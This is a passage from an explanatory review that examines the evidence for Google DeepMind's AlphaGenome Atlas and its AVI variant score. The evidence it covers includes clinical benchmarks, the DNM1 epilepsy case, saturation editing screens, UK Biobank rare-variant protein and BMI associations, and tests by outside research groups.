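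Cheng and colleagues trained AVI without clinical labels, which rules out the most direct form of circularity, but two indirect forms remain. First, laboratories usually call a variant benign if it is too common to cause the disease in question, and AVI learned from examples sorted by frequency. Keeping the test variants out of training would not fully solve this, because AVI would still learn which kinds of change tend to be common. Second, conservation influences both the labels and the scores.

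Circularity is a bigger problem for the absolute scores than for the comparison with rivals, since GPN-Star and CADD also rely on evolutionary evidence. Laboratories have consulted CADD for years, which may even bias some labels in its favour. Intronic variants may be an exception, because laboratories often judge them with programs such as SpliceAI. This would favour any score with a strong splicing input, and could explain some of AVI's lead over GPN-Star in introns. Experiments that edit the genome and measure the effect avoid circularity, because their results don't depend on prediction programs.

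### Patients with a known diagnosis

The last test comes closest to how a geneticist would use AVI. It used patients from the GREGoR Consortium, which looks for the causes of unexplained rare diseases. For patients whose disease-causing variant was already known, the Atlas team ranked all the candidate variants by AVI. According to Kahn, the known variant was among the top 50 in 29.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for CADD.

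In a group of 200 such patients, AVI would rank the cause in the top 50 for 59 people and CADD for 25. A team that read only AVI's top 50 would miss the cause for the other 141. In practice, teams also consider whether a gene fits the patient's symptoms and whether the variant's inheritance fits the family. AVI's ranking uses neither, so a team that combined it with this information should do better than 29.5%.

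Solved cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Researchers solved them with methods that work best for variants that change a protein or clearly disrupt splicing, so few of them probably involve variants in distant enhancers. The cases that remain unsolved may be harder for AVI as well. Because CADD is a general-purpose score, comparing AVI with it doesn't show how much AVI would add for a laboratory that already uses AlphaMissense for proteins and SpliceAI for splicing.

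## Laboratory measurements of predicted effects

The GREGoR Consortium also studies patients whose disease still has no known cause. Working with the consortium, Laura Covill and Anne O'Donnell-Luria of the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, used AVI to re-examine several of these cases. One patient had epileptic encephalopathy, a severe form of epilepsy that usually begins in early childhood and harms development. AVI gave a high rank to a variant in the gene *DNM1* that, according to Google DeepMind, earlier research had overlooked.

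### The *DNM1* variant

Kahn reports that splicing accounted for 69% of the variant's score. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant creates a false splice site in a version of the gene that only the brain uses, lengthening the protein by 13 amino acids. Researchers had already sequenced RNA from blood, which is much easier to sample than brain tissue, but the result was inconclusive because blood cells make very little of this part of the RNA. Laboratory experiments later confirmed the prediction, and the variant now counts as "likely pathogenic", which by convention means at least 90% certainty that it causes disease.

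The patient's variant is probably a change from G to A at position 128,225,994 of chromosome 9. Switzerland Omics uses this variant from the preprint as an example but doesn't name the gene. The position lies inside *DNM1*, and replacing a G with an A can create AG, the two letters at the end of almost every intron.

Normally the cell removes the whole intron, up to the AG just before the next exon. If the variant creates a new AG and the cell cuts there instead, 39 letters early, those letters stay in the RNA and the ribosome reads them as 13 extra codons. Because 39 is a multiple of three, the ribosome still reads the later codons correctly. With 38 or 40 extra letters, it would misread everything that follows and probably soon reach a stop codon.

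### How a slightly longer protein causes epilepsy

*DNM1* codes for dynamin-1, a protein that nerve cells use to recycle vesicles, the tiny sacs that hold their chemical signals. Dynamin-1 molecules form a ring around the neck of a new vesicle and pinch it off from the cell's outer membrane.

Parthasarathy, Ruggiero and colleagues had already linked this type of epilepsy to another non-coding variant in *DNM1*, in *A recurrent de novo splice site variant involving DNM1 exon 10a*. That variant also makes the cell cut too early, and it adds only two amino acids. The researchers call the mechanism "dominant-negative", meaning the altered protein interferes with the normal protein from the patient's other copy of the gene. If half of the dynamin-1 molecules are altered and molecules join rings at random, a ring of ten has only about one chance in a thousand (1/2¹⁰) of being entirely normal. A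 slightly longer protein can therefore do more harm than no protein from that copy, which would leave fewer rings but all of them normal.

A conference abstract, *De novo variants affecting DNM1 exon 10a cause severe developmental and epileptic encephalopathy*, reports that in brain tissue, vesicles had piled up against the outer membrane of the nerve cells, as expected if the cells could not pinch them off. It also reports that most *DNM1* RNA in the cortex of children contains exon 10a, the exon next to the two-amino-acid insertion. The brain-only version in the GREGoR case is probably the one with this exon.

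Geneticists had also described a patient whose variant, 46 letters before exon 10a, adds 15 amino acids to the protein. The mechanism AlphaGenome predicted was therefore already known in this gene, which makes the diagnosis more convincing. It also means a *DNM1* specialist might have recognised the variant without AVI, although a team searching a whole genome doesn't know in advance which specialist to ask.

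### Testing every change around the splice site

The researchers then tested 796 variants of a 265-letter stretch of *DNM1* in five cell lines. A stretch of that length has 795 possible single-letter changes, so the screen covered essentially all of them. The researchers measured how often cells with each variant used the alternative splice site. Google DeepMind reports that several nearby variants had effects similar to those of the patient's variant. If another patient has one of these variants, laboratories will already have evidence of what it does.

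AlphaGenome's splicing score ranked the variants slightly better than two older programs did. Its auPRC was 0.943, while SpliceAI scored 0.940 and Pangolin 0.939. AVI's splicing component also scored 0.943, but this is not independent evidence because AVI gets its splicing input from AlphaGenome.

A lead of 0.003 is tiny. If 100 of the 796 variants affected splicing and a program ranked all of them at the top, its auPRC would be 1. Moving just one of them from 100th place to 143rd would lower the auPRC by 0.003. Random error in the measurements could easily cause a difference of that size, so the screen gives no good reason to prefer AlphaGenome for predicting splicing to older programs such as SpliceAI, which would have predicted the effects of these variants almost equally well.

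Earlier research may have overlooked the variant because a program can rank a variant high among nearby variants and still give it a score too low for a laboratory to notice. The screen tested how well each program ranks variants within 265 letters of one gene, whereas a geneticist has to find one variant among thousands of candidates across the genome. AVI may have helped mainly by putting splicing, protein changes and gene regulation on one scale, so the team could work through a single list. Unlike SpliceAI, AlphaGenome also predicts splicing separately for each tissue, which helps explain why the blood test was inconclusive. Researchers could measure AVI's contribution by comparing the variant's rank among all of the patient's candidates under each program.

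The case shows that AVI can lead to a diagnosis. The team re-examined several unsolved cases, and a success in one of them isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

### Measuring whether cells survive

The *DNM1* screen measured splicing because the researchers already suspected a splicing fault. Saturation genome editing can detect harmful changes even when researchers don't suspect a particular mechanism. They make every possible single-letter change to a stretch of DNA in living cells, usually one change per cell, and see which cells keep growing.

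*Saturation genome editing of RNU4–2 reveals distinct dominant and recessive neurodevelopmental disorders* is an example of the method. *RNU4-2* is a short gene whose RNA helps the cell carry out splicing. The researchers used the editing tool CRISPR to cut the DNA upstream of the gene, and supplied replacement DNA that contained the variants. They used HAP1 cells, a human cell line with only one copy of most genes, so there was no second copy to make up for a damaged one. They then sequenced the cells' DNA on days 4 and 14 to see which variants had become rarer. In its simplest form, the score for each variant is

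function score = log₂(share of cells on day 14 / share of cells on day 4)

A harmless variant that stays at 0.2% of the cells scores 0. A variant that falls from 0.2% to 0.05% scores −2, because the cells carrying it died or grew more slowly than the others.

These measurements contain some error. When the researchers repeated the *RNU4-2* experiment, the two runs' scores for 539 variants had a correlation of 0.86. If the errors in the runs are independent and equally large, even a perfect model would reach a correlation of only about √0.86, or 0.93, with either run.

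The Atlas team compared AVI with other programs on ten such screens that it had held out for testing. AVI had the highest Spearman correlation with the measured effects in eight of them, according to Switzerland Omics. If AVI and a single rival each had an even chance of winning each screen, AVI would win at least eight about 5% of the time, and less often against more rivals. AVI's lead is therefore unlikely to be pure luck, but the number of wins doesn't show how large the lead is.

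These screens avoid the circularity of the ClinVar tests, but they work only for genes that the cells need to grow. HAP1 cells are not nerve cells and can probably survive without dynamin-1, so a survival screen would probably miss the *DNM1* variant. Most published screens also concentrate on the coding parts of genes and the letters right beside them. AVI can do well there because of AlphaMissense, its conservation inputs and its splicing predictions, even if its predictions for distant enhancers are poor. Finally, a variant that damages the protein and one that halves the amount of RNA may slow cell growth equally, so a good correlation doesn't confirm AVI's explanation of why a variant is harmful.

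### Sorting transcription factors

Zeitlinger and Weilert of the Stowers Institute distinguished transcription factors that only make DNA more accessible from those that also turn genes on. They also found repressors that leave DNA accessible but keep a gene from switching on.

These repressors are easy to misjudge from accessibility data alone, because biologists often take open DNA as a sign of an active enhancer. RNA predictions can correct this mistake. If destroying a motif leaves the predicted accessibility unchanged but raises the predicted RNA from a nearby gene, the factor that binds the motif is probably repressing that gene. A variant that damages the motif could cause harm by making the gene too active.

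Zeitlinger told Kahn that mapping thousands of these sites "would not have been possible" without the Atlas, because the experiments are so laborious. In four decades, she said, biologists have confirmed only a tiny share of the motifs that the model predicts. Most of the predictions therefore remain untested. Each factor's assigned role also depends on predicted changes in accessibility and RNA, so the role may be wrong if those predictions are wrong.

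The Atlas team tested part of this work in the laboratory with ChIP-nexus, a method for finding exactly where a transcription factor binds. Researchers fix the proteins in a cell to the DNA and break the DNA into pieces. They use an antibody to pull out one factor and the DNA attached to it, then add an enzyme that digests each strand from one end until it reaches the protein. Sequencing the remaining DNA reveals a "footprint" with a sharp edge on either side of the binding site.

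The footprints show binding in much finer detail than AlphaGenome's binding predictions, which give one value for every 128 letters. A motif is often only 6 to 20 letters long, so a 128-letter stretch may contain several. Stowers researchers had previously used ChIP-nexus data to train the model BPNet, which they presented in *Base-resolution models of transcription-factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*. For the Atlas, the data were used to check motifs that the team had derived from AlphaGenome's predictions.

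The team tested three transcription factors and found footprints at places where the Atlas had predicted their motifs. Some effects differed between cell types. The agreement between footprints and predictions suggests that AlphaGenome learned real binding sites from coarser data. But three is a small sample, since humans have roughly 1,600 transcription factors and the Atlas has more than 2,500 motifs. Footprints at predicted sites also don't show how many real sites the Atlas missed. And a factor can bind without affecting a nearby gene, so to confirm a motif's role, researchers would still need to damage it in living cells and measure the gene's RNA.

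### What a handful of sites can show

Experiments that change the DNA can show whether the variants they test cause an effect. If researchers alter one letter and the cell starts to use a different splice site, they can attribute the switch to that letter, whereas in a genetic study of patients a neighbouring variant could be responsible. The *DNM1* screen also measured splicing, so it directly tested the mechanism AlphaGenome had predicted.

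It is much harder to draw conclusions about the rest of the genome, mainly because the 796 *DNM1* variants all come from one short stretch, which the team studied because AVI had already pointed to a promising variant there. Accurate predictions at such a site are weak evidence that predictions for enhancers are accurate. The number of variants tested is a smaller problem. They make up only about one in 11 million of those in the Atlas, but checking the predictions for 796 randomly chosen variants would be enough to estimate the genome-wide share of correct predictions to within about 3.5 percentage points.

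The people who carried out these experiments, Covill, O'Donnell-Luria, Weilert and Zeitlinger, are also among the contributors Google DeepMind lists for the Atlas. A team presenting a new tool has good reason to feature the cases where it worked, though this doesn't make their measurements wrong. Avsec told Kahn that the predictions can point researchers "in the right direction" but that researchers should not treat them as "the universal truth".

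### The case for a test planned in advance

Switzerland Omics would like to see a larger test on variants of uncertain significance, which laboratories have found but cannot yet classify as harmful or harmless. Before any experiment, researchers would choose variants that represent several predicted mechanisms and decide how to compare the predicted and measured changes, ideally in direction, size and cell type. They would then introduce the variants into cells, organoids (small lab-grown pieces of tissue) or, where justified, living animals. Switzerland Omics considers this a lot to ask of an ordinary computational laboratory but reasonable for a project that includes Google DeepMind and the Broad Institute.

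The Atlas makes such a test easier because its predictions are already public. Any group can choose variants and compare new measurements with predictions made before the experiment, without involving Google DeepMind.

The test would have to include variants with low scores, because testing only high-scoring ones would reveal false alarms but not misses. Suppose researchers test 100 variants from the top 1% of the ranking and find that 80 have an effect, which looks excellent. They also test 100 from the other 99% and find that only 2 have an effect. Scaled up to the whole genome, the results would be:

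| Group | Share of all variants | Share with an effect | Effective variants, as a share of all variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1% | 80% | 0.80% |
| The rest | 99% | 2% | 1.98% |

The top group would contain only 0.80 / (0.80 + 1.98), or 29%, of the variants that have an effect. The other 71% would be scattered among billions of low-scoring variants. This estimate is very uncertain because finding 2 effects among 100 variants is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%. The top group might therefore contain between 10% and 77% of the variants that have an effect. Researchers would need to test many more low-scoring variants than high-scoring ones to narrow this range.

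Future screens should also include variants on which the programs disagree. AlphaGenome, SpliceAI and Pangolin performed almost identically in the *DNM1* screen, so even a much larger screen of the same type might not show which is most accurate. Testing a few hundred variants that AlphaGenome scores high and SpliceAI scores low, and as many with the reverse pattern, would give better evidence about which program to trust.

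Enhancers and promoters need the most attention, and large experiments on them are feasible. In *Saturation mutagenesis of twenty disease-associated regulatory elements at single base-pair resolution*, Kircher, Xiong and colleagues (2019) used massively parallel reporter assays to test mutations throughout 20 promoters and enhancers linked to disease. These assays can show whether a letter matters within an enhancer, but not whether AlphaGenome has linked the enhancer to the right gene 200,000 letters away. To test that link, researchers would have to edit the enhancer in its normal place in the genome and measure the gene's RNA in a cell type where the enhancer is active.

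## Population studies in the UK Biobank and other cohorts

If a variant changes a gene's activity, people who carry it should have more or less of the protein that the gene codes for. Researchers can therefore use data on people's DNA and blood to check predictions at far more sites than a laboratory can edit. The Atlas team did this with the UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million British volunteers. The study now has whole genomes for nearly all of them, according to *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants*. Older methods captured mostly common variants or only the exons, so geneticists still know relatively little about rare non-coding variants.

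### Too few carriers

In a group of 54,000 people, a variant with a frequency of 0.1% has about 108 carriers. Many variants are so rare that only one or two people in the group have them.

Researchers usually measure protein levels in standard deviations (SD), and about two-thirds of people are within one SD of the average. For a variant with *n* carriers, the strength of the evidence is roughly

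*z* = average effect in carriers × √*n*

A variant that lowers a protein by 1.5 SD has a large effect, but one carrier gives a *z* of only −1.5. If the variant had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this far from zero 13% of the time (*P* = 0.13).

A study that makes millions of comparisons needs a far lower *P* threshold to avoid false positives. In *Whole-genome sequencing analysis identifies rare, large-effect noncoding variants and regulatory regions*, Hawkes, Chundru and colleagues (2025) required a *P* below 2.95 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a single variant. That corresponds to a *z* of about 6.3, so a variant with an effect of 1.5 SD would need at least 18 carriers to reach it.

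The researchers used the genomes of 46,362 UK Biobank participants and the levels of 2,903 proteins in their blood to look for associations between each protein's level and variants within a million letters of its gene. They found 604 associations between individual rare non-coding variants and protein levels. They grouped even rarer variants by stretch of DNA, such as an enhancer or a 2,000-letter window, and tested each group as a whole.

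Pooling variants is easier in coding DNA, where a researcher can select those that introduce a stop codon and expect nearly all of them to reduce the amount of protein. Researchers have no such rule for enhancers, so a set of non-coding variants usually contains a few that are active and many that are inert. Some of the active variants may raise the amount of protein while others lower it.

### Burden, SKAT and ACAT

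Geneticists have several tests for such sets, and each suits a different mixture of variants.

A burden test compares everyone who carries any variant in the set with everyone who carries none. It works best if most of the variants change the protein's level in the same direction. If one variant raises the level by 2 SD, another lowers it by 2 SD, and each has nine carriers, the average effect is zero and a burden test detects neither effect.

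SKAT, the sequence kernel association test, avoids this problem by squaring the evidence for each variant before adding it up. The two variants have *z*-scores of 6 and −6, so in a simplified version of the test their squares add up to 72, compared with an expected total of about 2 if neither variant had an effect. SKAT therefore detects the set, but every variant with no effect adds random noise to the total.

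ACAT-V combines the variants' *P*-values so that the smallest have the most influence. If one variant has a *P* of 10⁻¹⁰ and 99 inert ones each have a *P* of 0.5, the combined *P* is about 10⁻⁸ when all have equal weight. That is 100 times larger than the active variant's own *P*, but still strong evidence. The test therefore suits sets in which only a few variants have an effect. ACAT-O combines the results of all three tests, which is useful when researchers don't know which mixture of effects to expect.

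In the 2025 study, Hawkes and colleagues found 357 independent associations between sets of rare non-coding variants and protein levels. In 74 of these, no single variant in the set was significant by itself. The burden test gave the strongest result for only 10 of the 357 sets (2.8%), compared with 38.6% of coding sets. The researchers concluded that non-coding sets probably mix variants with opposite effects and include many with no effect, and that choosing variants better would reveal more associations.

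### How removing inert variants strengthens a signal

Suppose 400 people each carry one rare variant in a region. For 25 of them the variant is active and lowers a protein by 2 SD. The other 375 carry inert variants. The formula for *z* then gives these results for a burden test:

| Set | Carriers of active variants | Carriers of inert variants | Average effect (SD) | *z* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
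| No filter | 25 | 375 | −0.125 | −2.5 | 0.01 |
| Loose filter | 20 | 80 | −0.4 | −4.0 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Strict filter | 9 | 0 | −2.0 | −6.0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

The strict filter discards almost two-thirds of the people with active variants, yet it gives by far the strongest evidence. It is also the only one of the three that would have passed the 2025 study's threshold of 8.71 × 10⁻⁹ for sets. A filter can therefore be useful for finding associations even if it misses most of the active variants.

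A filter strengthens the signal only if it keeps active variants more often than inert ones. Keeping a random quarter of the carriers would leave the average effect at about −0.125 but shrink *z* from −2.5 to about −1.25. This kind of study is therefore a fair test of how well a score ranks variants.

### Blood proteins and the Atlas

Gareth Hawkes, a research fellow at the University of Exeter, tested the Atlas on UK Biobank data. Switzerland Omics reports that the analysis covered 2,028 blood proteins in up to 54,189 participants and used non-coding variants with a frequency below 0.1%. Hawkes started with conventional sets of variants, kept only those in the top 1% of AlphaGenome or AVI predictions, and applied the usual tests.

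Adding the filtered sets increased the number of independent non-coding associations by 22%. An association is independent if it remains after adjustment for others nearby. After Hawkes also adjusted for single variants, including rare ones, already known to affect the proteins, 241 associations remained, of which 177 (73%) came from sets based on the Atlas.

The 22% is a better measure of what the Atlas added than the 73%, because researchers might have found some of the 177 associations behind the 73% without the Atlas. In the 2025 study, Hawkes and colleagues started with the strongest set near a gene, adjusted for it, and then looked for any remaining signal. If the new study used the same procedure, an Atlas set could replace an older set that had already detected the same signal. Conventional sets still supplied 64 of the 241 associations, so researchers have reason to keep using both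 kinds.

Older filters added less: in the 2025 study, 34 of the 357 associations appeared only when the researchers restricted the analysis to variants at highly conserved positions or in regions that vary little among people, which raised the total by about a tenth. A method that combines several annotations found 10.2% more associations with blood traits in the UK Biobank, according to *BayesRVAT enhances rare-variant association testing through Bayesian aggregation of functional annotations*. That study tested whole genes against different traits and used a different baseline, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable.

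With the Atlas sets, the strongest result came from burden tests or SKAT for more of the signals, and from ACAT-V for fewer. One would expect this shift if the filter had removed many inert variants, and it is harder to explain as an effect of just running more tests.

#### Errors in the underlying data

Missing DNA data can produce false associations in studies like this. In the 2025 study, 49 independent variants seemed to affect the protein CD177, but sequencing had barely covered one of the gene's exons. Most likely, the real cause lay in the missing stretch and the 49 variants were partly correlated with it. Hawkes and colleagues excluded proteins with this kind of problem, which left 1,026. The Atlas analysis included about twice as many, so it used either looser criteria or better data.

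A harmless enhancer variant can also seem to lower the protein's level if it is in linkage disequilibrium with a damaging coding variant. In 2025 the researchers adjusted for every coding variant in the gene to prevent this.

The researchers could not repeat the 2025 analysis in an independent group of people because they had no access to similar data. The Atlas analysis also used UK Biobank participants, so it is not an independent replication. One safeguard against overfitting is that AVI learned from variant frequencies, not protein levels, so its developers could not have accidentally tuned the score to these proteins. For coding variants, *Exome sequencing and analysis of 454,787 UK Biobank participants* reports that 81% of the associations that researchers could adequately test in another cohort were replicated.

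### From 526 variants to four

*PLA2G7* codes for a blood enzyme that Google DeepMind describes as linked to ageing. Hawkes tested a region in front of the gene with three versions of the same set of variants. JARVIS, the older filter in the comparison, uses machine learning to score non-coding variants based on how little each region varies among people.

| Variants kept | Number | Test with the smallest *P* | *P* | Equivalent *z* |
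|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rare variants | 526 | ACAT-O | 1.10 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.7 |
| JARVIS filter | 33 | ACAT-O | 3.59 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.6 |
| Top 1% by AVI | 4 | Burden | 1.74 × 10⁻¹³ | 7.4 |

The unfiltered set did not pass the study's threshold, though it would have come close if the threshold was similar to the one from 2025. With the AVI filter, *P* is about 63,000 times smaller, which corresponds to a 29% increase in *z*. Since *z* grows with the square root of the number of people, the same improvement without the filter would have taken roughly 1.7 times as many participants, or about 90,000 instead of 54,000. This is a large saving, because measuring thousands of proteins in another 36,000 people would be expensive.

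The important finding is the strong combined association of these four variants. The size of the AVI set is unremarkable, since a random 1% of 526 variants would also be about five.

Google DeepMind says the extra associations would otherwise have been undetectable in the statistical noise. *PLA2G7* is probably not a good example of this, because the JARVIS set was already significant, with a *P* value more than 200 times smaller than the 2025 threshold. The Atlas improved on JARVIS mainly by giving a stronger result and reducing the list from 33 variants to four, few enough for a laboratory to test easily one at a time.

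People who carry one of the four variants have on average 1.73 SD less of the protein, which puts a typical carrier below about 96% of the population. The earlier formula gives an estimate of (7.4 / 1.73)², or about 18 carriers, so the whole result may depend on fewer than twenty people out of 54,000.

Google DeepMind also highlights *EGLN1*, a gene that helps cells sense oxygen. The company says Hawkes could "pinpoint specific regulatory variants driving the abundance" of both proteins. "Driving" is too strong a word for an association, even a very convincing one.

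### Why the association does not confirm the mechanism

The *PLA2G7* result is good evidence that at least one of the four variants AVI selected has an effect, but weaker evidence that each of them does. With about 18 carriers in total, one variant might have 15 of them and produce nearly the whole signal, while the other three have no effect. A burden test estimates the average effect of a set, so it can't rule this out.

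The result also doesn't show how the variants work. A weaker binding site, disrupted splicing and less stable RNA would each lower the protein's level in the blood, so the association would look the same even if AlphaGenome had predicted the wrong mechanism.

The result may also be due to one of AVI's inputs from outside AlphaGenome. For non-coding variants, the most important of these is probably conservation, since AVI's inputs for protein changes add little outside genes. AVI might therefore choose the right variant because evolution has preserved its position, even if AlphaGenome is wrong about what the variant does. To measure AlphaGenome's own contribution, researchers could compare the sets of variants left in each region after filtering by conservation alone, by AlphaGenome alone and by AVI.

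Rare-variant studies do have an advantage over ordinary GWAS here. A common variant may be associated with a trait only because of a neighbour inherited with it. If several rare variants in the same enhancer are all associated with low levels of a protein, each would need its own neighbour that lowers the protein for neighbours to explain the pattern. The enhancer is therefore more likely to control the gene, provided the signal doesn't come from just one of the variants. To confirm this, a laboratory could edit each of the four *PLA2G7* variants into cells that express the gene and measure its RNA.

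### Body mass index

Blood proteins are a favourable test because a variant near a gene can affect that gene's protein quite directly. Body mass index (BMI) depends on many genes, several organs, and diet and other habits, so any one variant is likely to have a smaller effect. Researchers also can't limit their search to the region around one gene.

Hawkes applied the 1% filter to hundreds of millions of non-coding variants in the UK Biobank and found 19 regions associated with BMI. Google DeepMind's announcement and the University of Exeter's, *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas, identifying genetic regions*, both present the regions as a guide for further research. Neither announcement mentions a replication in another cohort, so the 19 regions remain candidates. The announcements also don't give the number of regions an unfiltered analysis would find, so the result doesn't show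 how much the Atlas helped.

The BMI results should be easier to replicate than the protein results, because height and weight are cheap to measure and other large projects have these measurements along with whole genomes. To study height, Hawkes, Beaumont and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-genome sequencing in 333,100 individuals*, combined genomes from several cohorts, using about 200,000 UK Biobank participants for the initial search. A similar study of BMI could show how many of the 19 regions replicate.

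### The direction of common variants' effects

Common variants have many carriers, but a GWAS does not show whether they raise or lower a gene's activity. The direction matters for medicine. If a variant raises both the risk of a disease and a gene's activity, a drug that blocks the gene's product might help, while one that boosts it might do harm.

AlphaGenome's developers tried to predict this direction for 18,537 credible sets from GWAS. They set a threshold at the score above which AlphaGenome gets the direction right for 80% of eQTLs. At least one variant passed this threshold in 49% of the sets. Under a stricter rule that weights each variant's score by its probability of being causal, the share was 11%.

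The three variants in the earlier credible set have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.06. Suppose the threshold is a score of 0.5 and only the third variant has a predicted effect, with a score of −2. The set counts under the looser rule, even though that variant has only a 6% chance of being the cause. It does not count under the stricter rule, because the weighted score is 0.06 × −2 = −0.12. If the first variant had the score of −2 instead, the weighted score would be −1.4 and the set would count under both rules.

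The looser rule also favours large sets, because each extra variant is another chance to pass the threshold. The 11%, or about 2,000 credible sets, is therefore the safer estimate of how often AlphaGenome can suggest a direction. It includes every set with a prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. The 80% accuracy was measured on eQTLs and may not carry over to GWAS variants, many of which have no matching eQTL.

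Geneticists usually infer the direction of effect by colocalisation, a statistical test of whether the same variant probably explains both a GWAS result and an eQTL. AlphaGenome and colocalisation inferred a direction for largely different sets of variants, so using both covers more of the genome. In the fifth of sets with the rarest variants, AlphaGenome did so for about four times as many sets as colocalisation, which fits with its not needing eQTL data for the variant in question. Gayoso and colleagues have since used AlphaGenome 2 to score 7 million common variants.

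### A study of ankylosing spondylitis

Ankylosing spondylitis is an inflammatory disease that can fuse the bones of the spine. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaGenome as one step in a search for the disease's causes. The study combined data on 7,551 patients and about 1.26 million other people from the UK Biobank, the Finnish project FinnGen and the Million Veteran Program in the United States.

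The GWAS found 26,178 significant variants in 30 regions. Fine-mapping with four methods narrowed these to 64 variants that at least three methods prioritised, and the researchers ran AlphaGenome on five of them. The strongest predictions were for rs79032618, near *ACTB*, a gene for the structural protein actin. Its scores were more extreme than those of 99% of common variants in six types of measurement, including chromatin accessibility and RNA. AlphaGenome predicted altered splicing and lower *ACTB* activity in the spleen.

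The agreement among six types of measurement makes the prediction more persuasive, but Meng and colleagues treat it as a reason to test the variant, not as proof that the variant causes the disease.

The GWAS gives further reasons for caution. For 48 of the 64 variants, more than half of the variation in results between cohorts was beyond what chance would explain. When the researchers left out FinnGen, only 13 of the 36 significant regions remained, compared with 34 or 35 when they left out one of the other cohorts. Some of that loss was inevitable, because FinnGen supplied half of the patients. The association at *ACTB* is also statistically stronger than the one at *ERAP1*, a well-established gene for the disease, even though Meng and colleagues do not name *ACTB* among the established genes. A new region with such a strong signal needs confirmation in another cohort, because AlphaGenome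 can predict a molecular effect for a variant whether or not its association with the disease is real.

The researchers also reduced the activity of three other genes, *TBKBP1*, *XCL1* and *TIMD4*, in a line of leukaemia cells. The resulting changes in inflammatory and immune genes supported a role for *TBKBP1* and *XCL1* in immune cells. These experiments did not include any of the five variants scored with AlphaGenome, so the predicted effect of rs79032618 on *ACTB* remains untested.

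## Tests by researchers outside the project

Outside groups began testing AlphaGenome soon after the preview opened in 2025. Their results range from good to barely better than chance, partly because the groups used different kinds of experiments and turned the model's thousands of predictions into a score in different ways.

### Two edited variants in a blood-group gene

People are Rh-positive if their red blood cells carry a protein made from the gene *RHD*. Liu and colleagues cite a survey of 2,493 Rh-negative blood donors in China. About three-quarters had lost the gene or had a clear fault in its coding DNA, and up to a quarter had non-coding changes, most of which affected splicing.

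Liu and colleagues used AlphaGenome to scan the gene and the 10,000 letters on either side for changes that would lower its activity in K562, a line of leukaemia cells. They picked two very rare variants, 12 letters apart, just past the point where the cell starts copying the gene. AlphaGenome predicted a large fall in RNA for one and a modest fall for the other. The researchers introduced the variants with a base editor, a tool that changes one DNA letter into another without cutting both strands. They then measured the amounts of the gene's RNA and of its protein on the cells' surface.

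Both measurements fell clearly in cells with the higher-scoring variant and less in cells with the lower-scoring one. Liu and colleagues describe the lower-scoring variant's effect inconsistently. They report a "marked reduction" in gene activity for both variants, but later write that edits at lower-scoring sites "failed to produce meaningful changes".

AlphaGenome passed this test, but the test was easy. A guess would order two variants correctly half the time, and damage so close to the start of a gene often lowers its activity. K562 is also one of the most thoroughly studied cell lines in ENCODE, which supplied much of the training data. The editor also changed some letters next to the higher-scoring variant, so that variant alone may not have caused the fall. Editing a few nearby letters that AlphaGenome predicts to be harmless would have made the test much stricter.

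### Nearly 39,000 variants in nerve cells

*Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation* (Salomon, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger test. The researchers grew human nerve cells from stem cells and used a massively parallel reporter assay to measure the effects of 38,968 variants, each in a piece of DNA 270 letters long. The pieces came from likely control elements within 50,000 letters of the start of a gene, mostly genes linked to brain or heart disease. Only 1,018 variants (2.6%) significantly changed a piece's activity.

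The researchers then checked how well several models separated those 1,018 variants from the rest:

| Model | auROC | auPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.50 | 0.026 |
| CADD | 0.52 | 0.029 |
| Enformer and AlphaGenome | 0.57–0.58 | about 0.034 |
| ChromBPNet, trained on the same type of nerve cell | 0.58 | 0.064 |
| AlphaGenome's encoder, with extra training on the assay | 0.78 | 0.27 |

AlphaGenome did no better than its predecessor Enformer, and its auPRC was only about 1.3 times that of a random ranking.

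Salomon and colleagues' scoring method probably explains some of this. They averaged AlphaGenome's predicted changes over all 11 types of measurement and all cell types, so a change that occurs only in nerve cells would barely affect the average. ChromBPNet, which predicts only accessibility but does so for the relevant cells, had an auPRC nearly twice AlphaGenome's. In the CAGI5 contest, by contrast, AlphaGenome's developers used predictions for the matching cell type.

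The assay also limits what any model can achieve. Most of the DNA pieces were about as active as scrambled DNA, which leaves little activity for a variant to reduce. Among pieces that differed clearly from scrambled DNA, AlphaGenome and Enformer reached an auROC of about 0.72 in the most active quarter and 0.55 in the least active. And a 270-letter piece lacks the surrounding DNA that AlphaGenome normally uses.

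The last row of the table shows the most encouraging result for AlphaGenome. Salomon and colleagues kept its encoder unchanged, trained a new final stage on their own measurements, and tested it on variants left out of training. The large improvement suggests that the encoder had already captured much of the relevant information and that the averaged scores obscured it. However, the training and test data came from the same assay in the same cells, so the new stage may perform less well on other assays or cell types. A laboratory would also need thousands of its own measurements to repeat this step.

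#### Rare and common variants

The study also bears on AVI, which learned to rank variants by treating rare ones as "impactful" and common ones as "neutral". Significant effects were almost equally frequent among variants of every frequency:

| Frequency in the population | Share with a significant effect |
|---|---|
| Above 5% | 2.1% |
| 1% to 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% or below | 2.8% |
| Seen on only one chromosome | 3.0% |

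Even the small rise in the last two rows may be an artefact, because Salomon and colleagues chose most of the rare variants for the large effects that Enformer predicted. Among rare variants chosen at random, the shares were 1.9% and 2.3%.

This suggests that rarity is a very noisy label for harm in enhancers. If variants that change an enhancer's activity are hardly more likely to be rare, AVI can learn little from frequency about which enhancer changes matter. The result doesn't refute AVI's approach, because AVI is meant to rank variants by likely harm, and natural selection may not remove variants that change an enhancer's activity only slightly.

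### Transcription factor binding

AlphaGenome outperformed a rival set of models in *DeepVRegulome* (2025), a study of how variants change the binding of transcription factors. The study introduced those models, so its researchers had no reason to favour AlphaGenome. Across 52 transcription factors, AlphaGenome's average auROC was 0.728, compared with 0.661 for the best of the new models. Borzoi's lead over them was smaller (0.679 to 0.638, on 61 factors), and Enformer's was too small to rule out chance. AlphaGenome also did better with a million letters of DNA than with 16,000, which supports its developers' choice of a long input.

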